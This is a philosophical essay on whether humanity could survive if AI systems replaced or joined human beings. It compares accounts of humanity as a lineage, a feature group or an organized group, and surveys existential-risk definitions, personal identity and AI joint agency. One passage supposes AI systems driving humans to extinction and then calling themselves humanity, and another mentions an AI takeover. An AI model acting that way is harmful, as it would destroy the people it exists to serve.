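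It is also doubtful that norms can bind anyone once the people who upheld them are gone. On Thomasson's account, the old racial categories ended when people stopped upholding them, and this didn't require the consent of people who had died. Costigan's Court needs a society that still respects the Constitution. If everyone alive today agreed that an AI system could never belong to humanity, this norm would last into Case 3 only if the AI systems kept it. They could decide that it was a prejudice and drop it, and it would then not prevent them from belonging to humanity.

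Epstein's anchors give the past a larger role. In *The Ant Trap* (2015), he argues that once people have set up the conditions for something, those conditions apply even to times and places where nobody has set them up. We can call Genghis Khan a war criminal, although the laws that define war crimes came centuries after him. By the same reasoning, we could apply our own conditions for humanity to a future in which nobody remembers them. If those conditions require human beings, then humanity ends in Case 3, and the AI systems could not change that. They would have a different kind of group with the same name.

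This makes the answer independent of what the AI systems call themselves, but our anchors may not settle it, because people have had little reason so far to draw a line between human beings and anything else that might claim to belong. The anchors may also allow for change, as the Tufts faculty can amend its own handbook. Suppose that over several generations human beings come to treat some AI systems as fellow members, with the same claims on everyone else, and that the last human beings die after this norm is well established. The AI systems would then belong under a norm that humanity had changed for itself. If they had instead driven human beings to extinction and called themselves humanity afterwards, no human norm would ever have admitted them. Humanity might therefore survive in only the first of these futures, even if both contained exactly the same AI systems doing the same things.

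Epstein also defines a social group as something that is made up of people, and only people, whenever it is made up of anything. If AI systems aren't people, then no social group in his sense could ever have AI members. He would have to say either that humanity ends in Case 3 or that it never was a social group. The second option is less strange than it sounds, since he doesn't count universities, nations or corporations as social groups either.

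Of the four accounts, this one makes it easiest for humanity to survive as AI. It requires no particular kind of body or ancestry, and no overlap between old and new members. On the series-of-stages account, something could also continue with only AI members, but it was unclear whether that thing would be humanity. Here, the norms could make it humanity. For the same reason, this account is the most open to the objection that survival becomes a matter of labels, especially if the norms that count are the ones in force at the time, since the AI systems could then end humanity by adopting another name. A defender can reply that much more than a name is at stake, because AI systems that took themselves to be humanity would have to keep its promises and answer for its crimes. But the AI systems could also agree to honor every human obligation as humanity's heirs, and it is hard to see what they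 would then add by saying that they were humanity itself.

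## What kind of group humanity is

The four accounts leave open whether humanity could survive as AI, partly because their implications depend on the kind of group. A court can survive the loss of all its members, a five-person panel may not survive the loss of one, and the group of people born in 1950 can't gain new members. Humanity might be all living human beings, a biological lineage, a feature group, an organized group, or a lasting body distinct from its members, as a corporation is distinct from its shareholders. Each view needs an explanation of why humanity didn't end when the last people alive in 1850 died, and the different explanations lead to different conclusions about newcomers that are AI systems rather than babies.

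### All living human beings

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* starts from the simplest candidate, the *Cambridge English Dictionary* definition of humanity as the collective of all living human beings. She takes "human" to mean *Homo sapiens*, since the other species of the genus *Homo* died out long ago. On this definition, humanity ends when the last *Homo sapiens* dies.

"All living human beings" more naturally means whoever is alive at the time in question, which is what the species rule picks out. It could also mean only the people alive today, but if humanity were just those people, it couldn't survive ordinary births and deaths. In a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli takes "us" to be the mereological sum of himself and each of his readers. He adds that treating humanity as an abstract entity wouldn't substantially change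 his main points. The choice would make a large difference to how long we last, but he also counts some of our distant descendants as "us", so he presumably doesn't mean a sum that is closed to newcomers.

On that reading, only Case 3 ends humanity. Ordinary succession doesn't, because babies are born before their elders have all died. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define human extinction this way in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Under their definition, neither a catastrophe that killed billions of people nor a loss of the ability to reproduce would be extinction until the last person died. They note that anyone who wants to count successors as preserving humanity's future would first have to define continuity.

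### Human beings without humanity

Finneron-Burns doubts that many people, when pressed, think humanity is simply all living human beings. She describes three cases in which human beings survive but humanity arguably doesn't.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. The paper claims that human extinction hasn't occurred, though humanity seems to be over. It notes that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped to found the study of existential risk, would also call the miserable survival of a small population an existential catastrophe. But Bostrom counts the permanent loss of a good future as an existential catastrophe, as well as extinction, so someone can agree with him and still think that humanity exists. When the last male northern white rhinoceros died in 2018, leaving two females,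 conservationists called the animals "functionally extinct", meaning that they still existed but had almost no future.

The case also raises the question of how many people humanity needs. If two are too few, are two hundred enough? Finneron-Burns takes the lack of a clear answer as further evidence that humanity is defined by what human beings can do. This argument is weak, because it is just as hard to say how much art or science humanity needs.

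In the Stupid Virus scenario, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. In another version, people depend on technology so heavily that they lose their intelligence. They are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or discover anything. If humanity hasn't survived such a change, it must consist partly in abilities and achievements.

The Stupid Virus is the most persuasive of the three cases, but a person with advanced dementia still belongs to humanity. If the virus infects people one at a time, each of them presumably still belongs too, and a group with eight billion members hardly seems extinct. Finneron-Burns could reply that the abilities belong to people collectively. A choir can keep a singer who has lost her voice, but it is hardly a choir if all its singers have lost theirs. Whether this reply works depends on whether humanity is defined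 by who belongs to it or by what its members do together.

In the Hell on Earth scenario, every human lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people wouldn't think humanity had survived, but this is harder to believe. If the government fell after a century and life improved, historians would describe a terrible period in humanity's history, not a hundred-year gap in its existence.

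She notes that flourishing might be part of what humanity is, or only part of what makes humanity valuable. On the second view, humanity could survive without flourishing, just as a house without a roof may be the same house even if nobody wants to live in it. She is unsure which view Johann Frick, a philosopher who thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, would take. But Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts a future in which humanity flourishes with one in which "humanity grimly soldiers on". Something that soldiers on still exists, so his wording fits the second view better.

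Much of what troubles people about the three cases can therefore be explained without saying that humanity has ended. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish biological survival from the survival of civilization and from people's influence over their future, any of which might be lost without the others. In their terms, the survivors of the Stupid Virus have avoided extinction but lost their civilization.

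### A biological lineage

One biological explanation for why the people of 1850 and the people of today belong to one continuing thing is that today's people descend from those of 1850. A list of who is alive at each moment doesn't explain why they belong together.

Philosophers traditionally thought of species as classes, much like gold. Anything with 79 protons in its nucleus is an atom of gold, wherever it is and wherever it came from. Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, argued that species are instead "individuals", by which he meant particular things with a location and a history. Marc Ereshefsky, another philosopher of biology, restates the argument in *Consilience Historicity and the Species Problem*. It goes roughly like this:

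1. Species evolve by natural selection.
2. Selection can change a species only if its organisms pass on their traits to later generations.
3. To pass on traits, the generations must be connected in space and time.
4. So the organisms of a species can't be scattered throughout the universe, as atoms of gold can.
5. So a species is an individual and not a kind.

On this view, an organism is a part of its species, somewhat as a cell is a part of a body. The philosopher Michael Ruse raised several objections, the first about what natural selection acts on. Ereshefsky answers them and considers the view's main point to be that species are historical entities. Someone who thinks of a species as a set of organisms can accept this too, by making descent a condition of membership.

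*What is an individual*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, borrows an example from *Star Trek*. Humanoids on the planet Arcturus V who were biologically identical to us still wouldn't be *Homo sapiens*, because they would have a separate history. A species that exists in one place and period can't arise independently somewhere else.

If humanity is a lineage, it normally continues by replacing all its members, as a body continues by replacing its cells. AI systems aren't anyone's biological offspring, so they couldn't be its new members. Humanity would survive in Cases 1 and 2, among the remaining human beings, and end in Case 3. Even AI systems that resembled us perfectly wouldn't continue the lineage, since the Arcturans also resemble us perfectly and aren't part of it.

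A lineage can still change a great deal. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage causes our descendants to evolve into what biologists would rightly call a new species. They still speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. He suspects that at least some people who study existential risk wouldn't call this our extinction. To cover such cases, he defines a property H that belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any other biological organisms properly related to them. The relation may be partly cultural as well as biological. But only organisms can have H, so an AI system without a biological body can't have it, however much of our culture it inherits.

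The verdict on Case 3 is less clear if the AI systems can produce human beings. If they raise children from frozen embryos, the lineage has plausibly never stopped, because the embryos were alive throughout. Suppose instead that there are no embryos, and the AI systems build human cells from digital records of human DNA a thousand years after the last person died. A biologist who requires an unbroken chain of living cells would say that the lineage had ended and that these people were copies. But Hull's argument depends on traits passing between connected generations, and here the traits would pass through a file, whereas the Arcturans have no such connection to us. It is reasonable to think that the new people, though not the AI systems, would resume the human lineage.

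Hull also thought his view had implications for evolutionary accounts of science. Languages and theories have histories of descent, and AI systems that learn from human writing may well continue them. But people aren't parts of these lineages. Newton didn't descend from Galileo, for example, even though his mechanics descends partly from Galileo's. If the lineage of ideas continued in Case 3, human thought would have survived in a sense, but the human lineage would still have ended.

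If humanity is a lineage, it is an odd example of a social group and may not be one at all. A species of cuckoo can last for a million years without norms, offices or members that know it exists. On this view, the dispute between Ritchie's structures and Thomasson's norms has little bearing on whether humanity survives.

### A feature group

In Ritchie's terms, humanity might be the feature group of everyone who is human, but this is uninformative until we know what the feature is. If being human means descending from the human lineage, the verdicts are the same as before. The feature could instead be one that people have whatever their ancestry, such as walking on two legs or using language.

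Hull and the biologist Michael Ghiselin thought evolution left no room for a human nature. Species vary and change, so there is no trait that an organism must have to be human. Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, defends a more modest notion, on which human nature consists of the traits that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. Walking on two legs belongs to human nature even though some people can't walk. This notion seems compatible with biology, but it doesn't provide the feature we are looking for, because we have to know who the humans are before we can find out which traits they tend to have.

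Finneron-Burns considers a definition of humanity that leaves out biology and refers instead to achievements such as science and art, abilities such as reason, and flourishing, including people's relationships. She notes that humanity, so defined, could continue without human beings, for example as uploads (human minds copied onto computers) or conscious AI systems. These could make music, do science and have emotions, and perhaps live longer and more comfortably than we do. Bostrom and Toby Ord, who also writes about existential risk, define humanity broadly enough to include at least some such beings.

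This definition fits ordinary succession fairly well, since children acquire the abilities as they grow up, but newborn babies are an awkward case. Humanity would survive in Cases 1 and 3 if the AI systems had the abilities. Case 2 couldn't happen, because the human beings outside humanity would also have the abilities and would therefore belong to it.

The definition is also too broad. If the Arcturans reason, sing and flourish, they already belong to humanity, even though nobody on Earth has met them. Humanity could then survive even if the Earth were destroyed and nobody escaped. Bostrom avoids this by requiring humanity to have originated on Earth. This condition is historical, so even a definition designed to ignore our species seems to need some line of descent.

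Finneron-Burns's own definition adds a biological condition to the abilities. She proposes that humanity is "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". On this definition, humanity ends in Last Man Standing, the Stupid Virus and Hell on Earth. It also ends when AI systems or uploads replace human beings, even if they can do everything human beings can. She thinks it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without human beings than for human beings to go extinct.

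By her definition, humanity wouldn't survive in Case 1 just because some human beings were left. A small population with its own schools, arguments and music could be enough. But if AI systems did all the thinking and billions of comfortable people lost their ability to reason, humanity would have ended even if nobody died early. This would be the technological version of the Stupid Virus. In Case 2, the human beings outside would be humanity only if they still had a culture and lived well.

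Finneron-Burns acknowledges that anyone who thinks humanity's survival requires human bodies has to explain why those bodies matter. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may make no difference from a cosmic point of view whether humans or robots do science, but it may matter to us that humans do it, because we feel kinship with other humans.

Sauchelli doesn't find this persuasive. People may feel this kinship, but he thinks it can't justify a choice, such as one between policies, without a strong enough reason why it *should* matter to us. Many people have also felt a special kinship with their own race, and we don't usually think this feeling justified much.

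The objection works well against an argument about what to value, but less well against a claim about what the word "humanity" means. Humanity might have to consist of human beings just as dodos have to be birds of a certain kind, whether or not anyone has a reason to care about dodos. But Finneron-Burns chooses her definition partly because it reflects what people value about human beings, so she can't dismiss the objection so easily. The biological requirement would be easier to defend if she based it on descent. The requirement of flourishing would remain doubtful, since Hell on Earth gives it little support.

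### An organized group without a charter

Unlike the travel-grant committee, humanity has no regulations, no procedure for admitting members and no way of making decisions as a group. It also doesn't meet Ritchie's original conditions for organized groups, since people neither choose to belong to it nor share intentions as its members.

International institutions don't make humanity an organized group. The members of the United Nations are states, and it can't admit a person to humanity or expel one. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea comes closer, because it gives the rights to minerals under the deep ocean to "mankind as a whole" and sets up an authority to act on mankind's behalf. But it doesn't define mankind, and states run the authority. Mankind can benefit from this arrangement without being organized, just as a baby can benefit from property that a trustee manages.

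People sometimes say that humanity ought to end poverty or limit climate change, which might suggest that it can act. Wringe (2020) argues that the world's population could have obligations even though it isn't an agent. The usual objection is that nobody ought to do what they can't do, and only agents can do things. He replies that people can do things together without forming an agent. For example, passengers on a train could lift a fallen tree off the track, though they have nobody in charge and have never met. If he is right, humanity's obligations aren't evidence that it is organized.

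Some groups may need even less than a shared project. In *Collectivities without Intention*, Elizabeth Cripps argues that individuals form a collectivity if and only if they depend on one another to achieve a common goal or satisfy a fundamental interest, whether or not they acknowledge it. By this test, the world's population probably forms a collectivity today, since everyone depends on everyone else not to wreck the climate or start a nuclear war.

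But this kind of unity is recent. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, its people lived for thousands of years without outside contact until Europeans arrived. They and the people of medieval France didn't depend on one another for anything. If humanity were the collectivity of mutually dependent people, either the Tasmanians didn't belong to it or it didn't yet exist. Both conclusions are absurd. Finneron-Burns similarly notes that, under the dictionary definition, separate populations on different planets would still be one humanity.

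Fine's view that groups range from less structured to more structured allows a better version of this candidate. Humanity has some structure in the relations between parents and children, teachers and pupils, buyers and sellers, and neighboring peoples. Much of this structure extends through time. Frick imagines a future in which each human generation starts from nothing, with no knowledge that earlier ones existed. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

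Machines could raise each generation from embryos after the previous one had died, and teach it nothing about the past. Every generation could have its own language, laws and science. Each would pass Finneron-Burns's test, since its members would have human bodies, reason, a culture and perhaps good lives. But the generations would be related only by descent, so nobody could finish a cathedral that earlier people began, apologize for what they did, or translate their poems.

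Frick's wording suggests that part of humanity would remain, and he doesn't say that humanity would have ended. His forgetful generations are useful to compare with the AI systems in Case 3, who might finish the cathedrals and translate the poems but would have no human ancestors. Anyone who thinks humanity survives among the forgetful generations must value descent over memory, while those who think it ended with the first of them have a reason to take the AI systems' claim seriously.

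If humanity is an organized group, it survives ordinary succession only because older people teach younger ones, who then take over their roles. Whether it would survive replacement by AI depends on the conditions for occupying those roles. But people could also leave such a group by withdrawing from their roles, which is a reason to doubt that humanity is one. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean drive visitors away and have almost no contact with the rest of the world, yet nobody concludes that they have left humanity.

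### A lasting body distinct from its members

Finneron-Burns notices that philosophers often write about humanity as if it were "some corporate entity" that doesn't depend on the particular people in it. Her main example is Ord, who writes of human cooperation forming something greater than ourselves and of "our" long future. She doesn't expect to make any scientific discoveries in the rest of her life, yet Ord's "our potential" includes her. She infers that humanity as Ord describes it would be the same thing even if every person in it were different.

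The inference is plausible, but the word "our" is weak evidence for it. English football fans born in 1990 say "we won the World Cup in 1966". They may be referring to a lasting team, or they may just be identifying with earlier people. Ord's "our future" could likewise refer just to what later people do, not to the future of a lasting group.

Another argument is that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of the people in it, so the two seem to be different things. Finneron-Burns points out that we could improve people's lives in ways that shorten humanity's existence, or lengthen its existence by making people's lives worse, as sharp cuts in carbon emissions might. But present people's interests can also conflict with those of future people, and this explains the climate example without treating humanity as something separate from people.

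She also compares humanity with a forest. We can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without making more Sphinxes, but we can preserve a forest only by planting more trees, because each tree dies. The comparison suits the ordinary succession of generations well, since a forest is distinct from its present trees but still depends on having some. If pines gradually replaced all the oaks, most people would probably say that the same forest had changed. If wind turbines replaced them, there would be no forest left, even if the turbines stood in the same places and the site kept its name. The comparison doesn't settle whether AI systems are more like the pines or the turbines.

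Even if humanity is a lasting body, whether it could survive as AI depends on what keeps that body in existence. A species, as Hull understands it, is also a lasting thing distinct from any of its organisms. Reproduction keeps the human species going, while the law keeps a corporation going. The view that humanity is a lasting body is best understood as the claim that it can outlast its members, which is true on any account that allows for ordinary succession. The claim that it could also outlast human beings needs a further argument.

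### How the candidates compare

The candidates agree about ordinary succession and divide over AI:

| If humanity is | Ordinary succession | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All living human beings | Survives while anyone is alive | Survives, with only human members | Survives as the human beings "outside" | Ends |
| A biological lineage | Births continue it | Survives, with only human members | Survives as the human beings "outside" | Ends, unless AI systems produce new human beings |
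| A feature group defined by abilities | Survives as children acquire the abilities | Survives, with AI members too | Can't happen, since the human beings belong | Survives |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Survives while people keep all three | Survives if the remaining people keep all three | Survives if the people "outside" keep all three | Ends |
| An organized group | Survives if newcomers take over the roles | Survives if its places stay filled | Survives if AI systems can fill every place | Survives if AI systems can fill every place |
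| A lasting body distinct from its members | Survives while something sustains it | Depends on what sustains it | Depends on what sustains it | Depends on what sustains it |

The entries for AI members assume that the AI systems have the relevant abilities.

The view that humanity is a lineage fits the clear cases best. It includes newborn babies, isolated islanders, people with dementia and everyone who lived before there were cities, and it excludes the Arcturans. It also explains why the people of 1850 and the people of today make up one humanity, which the view that humanity is just a list of living people doesn't. The view that humanity is an organized group gets several of these cases wrong. So in the sense of "humanity" that includes all these people, humanity probably no longer exists in Case 3.

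Most of us would feel that Frick's generations had lost something that belonged to humanity but isn't part of the lineage. Perhaps the word "humanity" sometimes refers to the lineage and sometimes to the long shared enterprise its members have carried on, much as Hawley thinks "university" can refer to the people alone or to the people with their buildings. When people say that humanity learned to write about five thousand years ago, they seem to mean the enterprise rather than the species, most of whose members couldn't write until the twentieth century. Only human beings have taken part in the enterprise so far, so nobody has had to decide whether participants must be human.

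## Whether an AI system could be a member of humanity

Researchers who study existential risks worry about human extinction and equally permanent losses. They can't say when humanity would have ended without saying what it includes, and several of their best-known definitions leave room for members who aren't human beings.

### Definitions that look beyond the species

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently ruins its prospects. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage in which he uses "humanity" to mean all such life, because the biologists' concept of a species needn't match what we have reason to value. He thinks it needn't be a catastrophe if our descendants evolved, or altered themselves with technology, until they could no longer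 interbreed with people like us. However, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, notes that in 2002 he described the danger as one to "humankind as a whole", which sounds like our own species.

Taken literally, the wider definition is too broad. If human beings died out and octopuses evolved the intelligence to do engineering and philosophy fifty million years later, they would meet it, because they would be intelligent and come from Earth. But Bostrom wrote in 2009 that a species that evolved to take our place wouldn't strictly be part of humanity's future. Newcomers apparently need a closer connection with us than a shared planet.

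In *The Precipice*, Ord asks readers to count as part of humanity any new kinds of moral agents to whom we "give rise". He concentrates on humanity because human beings are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. His definition excludes octopuses that evolve into moral agents without our help, and includes AI systems that people build, if they are moral agents. But "give rise to" is loose. If radioactive waste from our power stations had caused the mutations that made the octopuses clever, we would in a sense have given rise to them, though they would have learned nothing from us.

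Ord is also stipulating what "humanity" means in his book. California's Fish and Game Code defines "fish" to include invertebrates, and in 2022 an appeals court held that the state could therefore protect bumblebees under its endangered species law. Just as the ruling doesn't show that bees are fish, Ord's definition specifies which futures he is concerned about but doesn't show that an AI system would belong to humanity. That would take a further argument.

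Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds two faults with defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. Every species dies out eventually, so only premature extinction is catastrophic. And the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by another species, or by AI of our own making, needn't be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the replacement has what makes human beings special, which she takes to be intelligence and sentience (the capacity to feel such things as pleasure and pain). Her revised definition is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

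In a footnote, Greaves adds that even a takeover by AI without feelings might not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Those beings needn't resemble us or know that we existed. It would be strange to call them members of humanity, and Greaves doesn't. She is asking which outcomes would be terrible, and an outcome without humanity could still be good.

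### Organisms or minds

Sauchelli complains that this literature rarely explains who "we" are. He looks for an answer in personal ontology, the study of what kind of thing each of us most basically is. He considers animalism, the theory that each of us is a human organism, and the psychological approach, the theory that each of us is a mind or a self, which normally depends on an organism but isn't identical to it.

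If someone on life support will never think or feel again, an animalist says that the person still exists, while on the psychological approach only the body does. Many people think that if a surgeon moved your brain into another body, and your memories and character went with it, you would go too. This intuition favors the psychological approach.

Sauchelli's argument about AI then runs roughly as follows:

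1. In debates about existential risk, "humanity" refers to us, whatever we turn out to be.
2. If we are essentially organisms, nothing that isn't an organism can be one of us.
3. If we are essentially minds, an AI system can be one of us only if it has the kind of mental life that makes us what we are.
4. If that mental life needs a biological basis, only an AI system made of suitable biological material could have it.
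5. If it doesn't, a digital system could have it, and could then be one of us.

Line 2 holds even if an animalist widens "us" to include anything with property H, which our evolved descendants could have but a digital system couldn't. Sauchelli suspects that H may be a poor account of anyone's nature because it is an open-ended list of alternatives. It would be odd if your most basic nature were to belong either to our species or to some other species that may never exist.

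On the psychological approach, H is at most something we happen to have, like hair. Some transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, hope to live on as uploads. Sauchelli points out that they can't consistently define humanity's extinction as the loss of every being with H, because they expect to survive without it.

Lines 4 and 5 depend on how minds relate to matter. Some theories hold that, given the laws of nature, consciousness requires living nervous tissue. For these theories, Sauchelli describes a modified property, H*, which includes having a biological nervous system of the right sort. A conscious superintelligence made of such tissue might then be one of us, but people who worry about AI rarely have such a system in mind. Functionalists hold that what makes something a mental state is what it does, whatever it is made of. Sauchelli says that if they are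 right, a digital system with consciousness and the right continuity among its mental states might count as one of "our exceptionally gifted brethren". In that case, if a pandemic killed every human being and left only such systems, some of us would have survived.

He doubts that any present AI system is one of us, because he isn't convinced that the laws of nature allow our kind of consciousness in a digital or other non-biological form. If they don't, no future digital system could be one of us either. He doesn't argue for this doubt, and he separates it from the question of how we should treat AI systems. Some animals deserve moral consideration without being part of humanity, and he thinks the same could be true of AI.

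### People who replace their own bodies

Sauchelli tests the widened form of animalism with an imaginary disaster. The environment deteriorates so badly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological material. At the end, only the upper parts of their brains, or their nervous systems, are still organic. They might return to biological bodies later. Sauchelli thinks such a large break in biological organization would end the original organisms, so an animalist would have to call the process extinction even if it went perfectly. Many people who worry about existential risk wouldn't call it extinction, and he suggests they adopt the psychological approach.

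An animalist could reply that the original organisms survive in a badly reduced state, since their nervous systems are alive throughout. But suppose Sauchelli is right that these people are still members of humanity although they are no longer organisms. It wouldn't follow that something that had never been a human being could become a member. Similarly, a club may let members who move abroad keep their membership and still refuse applications from people who have always lived abroad.

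On the psychological approach, the people in the disaster survive because their later memories and plans are connected with their earlier ones. An AI system trained last year has no earlier life to be connected with in this way, but neither does a newborn baby, who belongs to humanity. So a theory of how each of us continues to exist doesn't explain how anyone becomes a member of humanity.

Being the same basic kind of thing as we are isn't enough to make a newcomer a member of humanity, either. If we are organisms, so are giraffes, and if we are minds, dogs may be minds too. It also isn't obvious that all the members of a group must be the same basic kind of thing, since Hawley's Institute of Philosophy has both people and university departments as members. Line 2 of Sauchelli's argument therefore works if humanity is a biological kind or lineage, but not if it is a shared enterprise that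 might include different sorts of participant.

### Three grounds for belonging

There seem to be three grounds on which a newcomer might belong to humanity. It might descend from earlier members, have a mind like theirs, or take part in their shared practices, such as speaking, trading, making promises and doing science. Most adults meet all three, so we rarely need to separate them. Other cases do separate them:

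| | Descends from humanity | Has a mind like ours | Takes part in our practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | Yes | Not yet | Hardly |
| Arcturans who have never met us | No | Yes | No |
| Arcturans who have lived on Earth for generations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Octopus engineers of the far future | No | Perhaps | No |
| AI system trained on human writing | Culturally, not biologically | Disputed | Partly |

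The baby belongs to humanity through descent alone. The first Arcturans don't belong, so having a mind like ours isn't enough for membership. The Arcturans on Earth are harder to judge. They would never be human beings, but if they taught in our schools and sat on our juries, people might well say that they had joined humanity.

An AI system has no parents, but being trained on human writing gives it some claim to human descent. Engineers make a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, by adjusting billions of numbers until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of which people wrote. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, stress that such models start without built-in assumptions about language, so their ability with it comes largely from that collection. They contrast this with AlphaZero, a program that learned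 chess and Go by playing against itself and played better as its developers removed human input. Language models have inherited far more from people than AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess.

This inheritance may weaken over time. If later AI systems learn mainly from other AI systems, or from their own experience, their relationship to human culture might be roughly like that of modern chess programs to the people who invented the game. A chain of teaching would still connect them to us. But human culture also moves away from its origins, and people today do not need to have read anything from the Bronze Age to belong to humanity.

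Getting its content from human writing isn't enough to make an AI system a member of humanity, since a printed encyclopedia does that too. Lavazza and Vilaça therefore combine descent from humans with likeness of mind. They imagine that the Earth becomes uninhabitable for carbon-based life, so people create silicon successors with typically human dispositions and as much human knowledge as possible, without uploading anyone's mind into them. In Jansen's terms, though, these beings might be humanity's successors without being members of it.

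Likeness of mind is the most disputed ground for membership. One question is whether a language model's words are about anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument by Jumbly Grindrod that they are. He relies on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's idea that a word refers to something when its job depends on a mapping between the word and the world. Grindrod argues that language models exploit such mappings, so their words can be true or false. The overview replies that this doesn't show that the model means anything by them, since a map of London can be accurate without having any beliefs about London.

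Chai and Railton focus instead on what a system can do. They list seven capacities that make something more or less of an agent, including representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, planning, learning from surprises and acting without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and a robot vacuum cleaner both have a little agency. More sophisticated agents can also plan jointly with others, reflect on themselves and regulate their behavior by norms. On this approach, a system's likeness to us is a matter of degree and could be high in planning but low in emotion. But the approach doesn't settle whether the system feels anything, which Greaves and Sauchelli both consider essential.

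### Acting together

AI systems have changed most on the third ground, shared practices. Noller (2025) describes AI as a part of human life that evolves with us, shaping our practices, intentions and norms and being shaped by them. But the same is true of horses and the printing press, so if participation is to make something a member, it has to mean more than having an influence.

Philosophers who study shared agency have tried to say what it means to act together. The most influential account is Michael Bratman's. According to *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Bratman thinks that when two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it, and that they do so by way of both their intentions. Each one's intention persists only if the other's does, both know all this, and they respond to each other as they work. On this account, an AI system would need intentions about other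 people's intentions to act together with them.

Miller (2025) argues in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* that existing robots can't meet such conditions. When two men lift a piano onto a truck, each pursues a goal that he has only because the other has it too, and each believes the other is doing his part. Two robots could lift the same piano, adjusting to each other's movements with neither in charge. Miller calls this a "joint doing", because the robots have no beliefs or intentions and people gave them their function.

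He allows that a robot could fill a simple organizational role, such as moving furniture around a warehouse. But he argues that it can't fill institutional roles, such as those of police officers and teachers, which carry rights and duties that are partly moral. His reasons are that a robot doesn't choose its ultimate ends, and that it can't act for the sake of moral considerations because it doesn't care about anything.

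The first reason is weaker than the second, because new police officers don't choose what the police are for either. Miller replies that officials still have to work out what a vague end requires in new circumstances. For example, President Truman and many others had to decide what winning the war meant in 1945. Using an atomic bomb was unprecedented, so Miller thinks that AI systems relying on past data couldn't have filled the key roles. But AlphaZero learned from its own games and made entirely new moves. Chai and Railton add that people set most of the goals of AI systems for now, but that the idea of agency doesn't require this.

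Miller's second reason is harder to answer, because an AI system could choose its own goals without caring about anyone. But the argument concerns people who hold offices, and newborns belong to humanity even though they hold no offices and have no moral views. If Miller is right, an AI system can't be a judge, but it could still belong to humanity on some other ground. It would have a much weaker claim to be a participant in the enterprise.

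Other philosophers propose weaker conditions for joint action. Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, objects that the usual conditions are so demanding that they exclude children and animals. She proposes a category of "asymmetric quasi-social" joint action, in which the two sides needn't meet the same conditions. When a parent and a two-year-old build a tower of blocks, the parent does most of the planning, but they are still building it together. The comparison gives only limited support to the case for AI, because the child already belongs to humanity whether or not she takes part in joint action.

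Salomone-Sehr denies that acting together requires shared intentions. On his account, people act together when their actions conform to a plan and the plan helps explain why they do. Engineers and AI agents who work through one project schedule would easily qualify, but perhaps so would a farmer and an ox that plow a field according to the farmer's plan. Weaker requirements for acting together also make it weaker evidence of membership.

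*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that human beings and AI systems can jointly form a single agent without sharing any consciousness. They do so if their goals align, each contributes what the other lacks, and their interaction is stable and reliable. One example is a doctor who understands a patient's circumstances and works with a system that finds patterns in thousands of scans. Critics object that this test would also count ordinary tools as parts of a mind. The paper answers by distinguishing contributions that make up the thinking from those that assist it.

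Even if this succeeds, it doesn't make the AI system a member. A person's liver is part of a single agent, the person, without belonging to any group. The paper also denies that an AI system understands human values, and compares expecting it to do so with expecting a calculator to enjoy the beauty of mathematics. An AI system described this way seems more like an organ than a fellow member of a group.

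### Promises

Commitment, which distinguishes Gilbert's two walkers from strangers on the same path, may be a better test of participation than coordination. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) similarly describes a plan in a team that includes AI agents as a form of joint commitment between the participants. It also notes that writing a goal in machine-readable form doesn't ensure that people and agents understand it in the same way. If an AI agent abandons a shared plan halfway through, its human teammates lose something, but it is less clear that the agent has wronged them.

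Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model doesn't choose what it writes or commit itself to it. The model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, then usually picks one partly at random. Keshet thinks that this randomness isn't choice, and that the text has meaning only because people give it meaning. Keshet considers and rejects replies from functionalists and from philosophers who think that free will is compatible with determinism. But part of the argument may apply to humans too. If a complete description of a system in terms of probabilities left no room for commitment, a complete enough description of a human brain might leave none for us. The argument therefore rests mainly on the claim that our thoughts have meaning in their own right, while a model's outputs get theirs from us.

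*Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* distinguishes being committed to a norm from merely conforming to it, as a car with a speed limiter conforms to the speed limit. It argues that the difference is a capacity for "meta-reflection", which it explains in terms of how a thinker uses limited resources. A machine could pass this test. The paper examines cases from humans, other animals and artificial systems, and partly aims to tell engineers what they would have to build. If the test is right, whether an AI system can make a promise is partly an engineering question.

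### A seat on the committee

Suppose the university gives q's seat on the travel-grant committee to an AI system, with a full vote. *(AI)gential Replacement*, one of several related papers whose abstracts appear with *AI Declaration*, argues that the system is now a member. It proposes that an AI system is a member of a group when it fills an "agential role", a position with the power to make decisions that count as the group's own. The system needn't know or intend anything. The paper argues that if every machine that helps a group were a member, even simple equipment would count, but if members had to be conscious, an organization run largely by AI systems would have almost no members.

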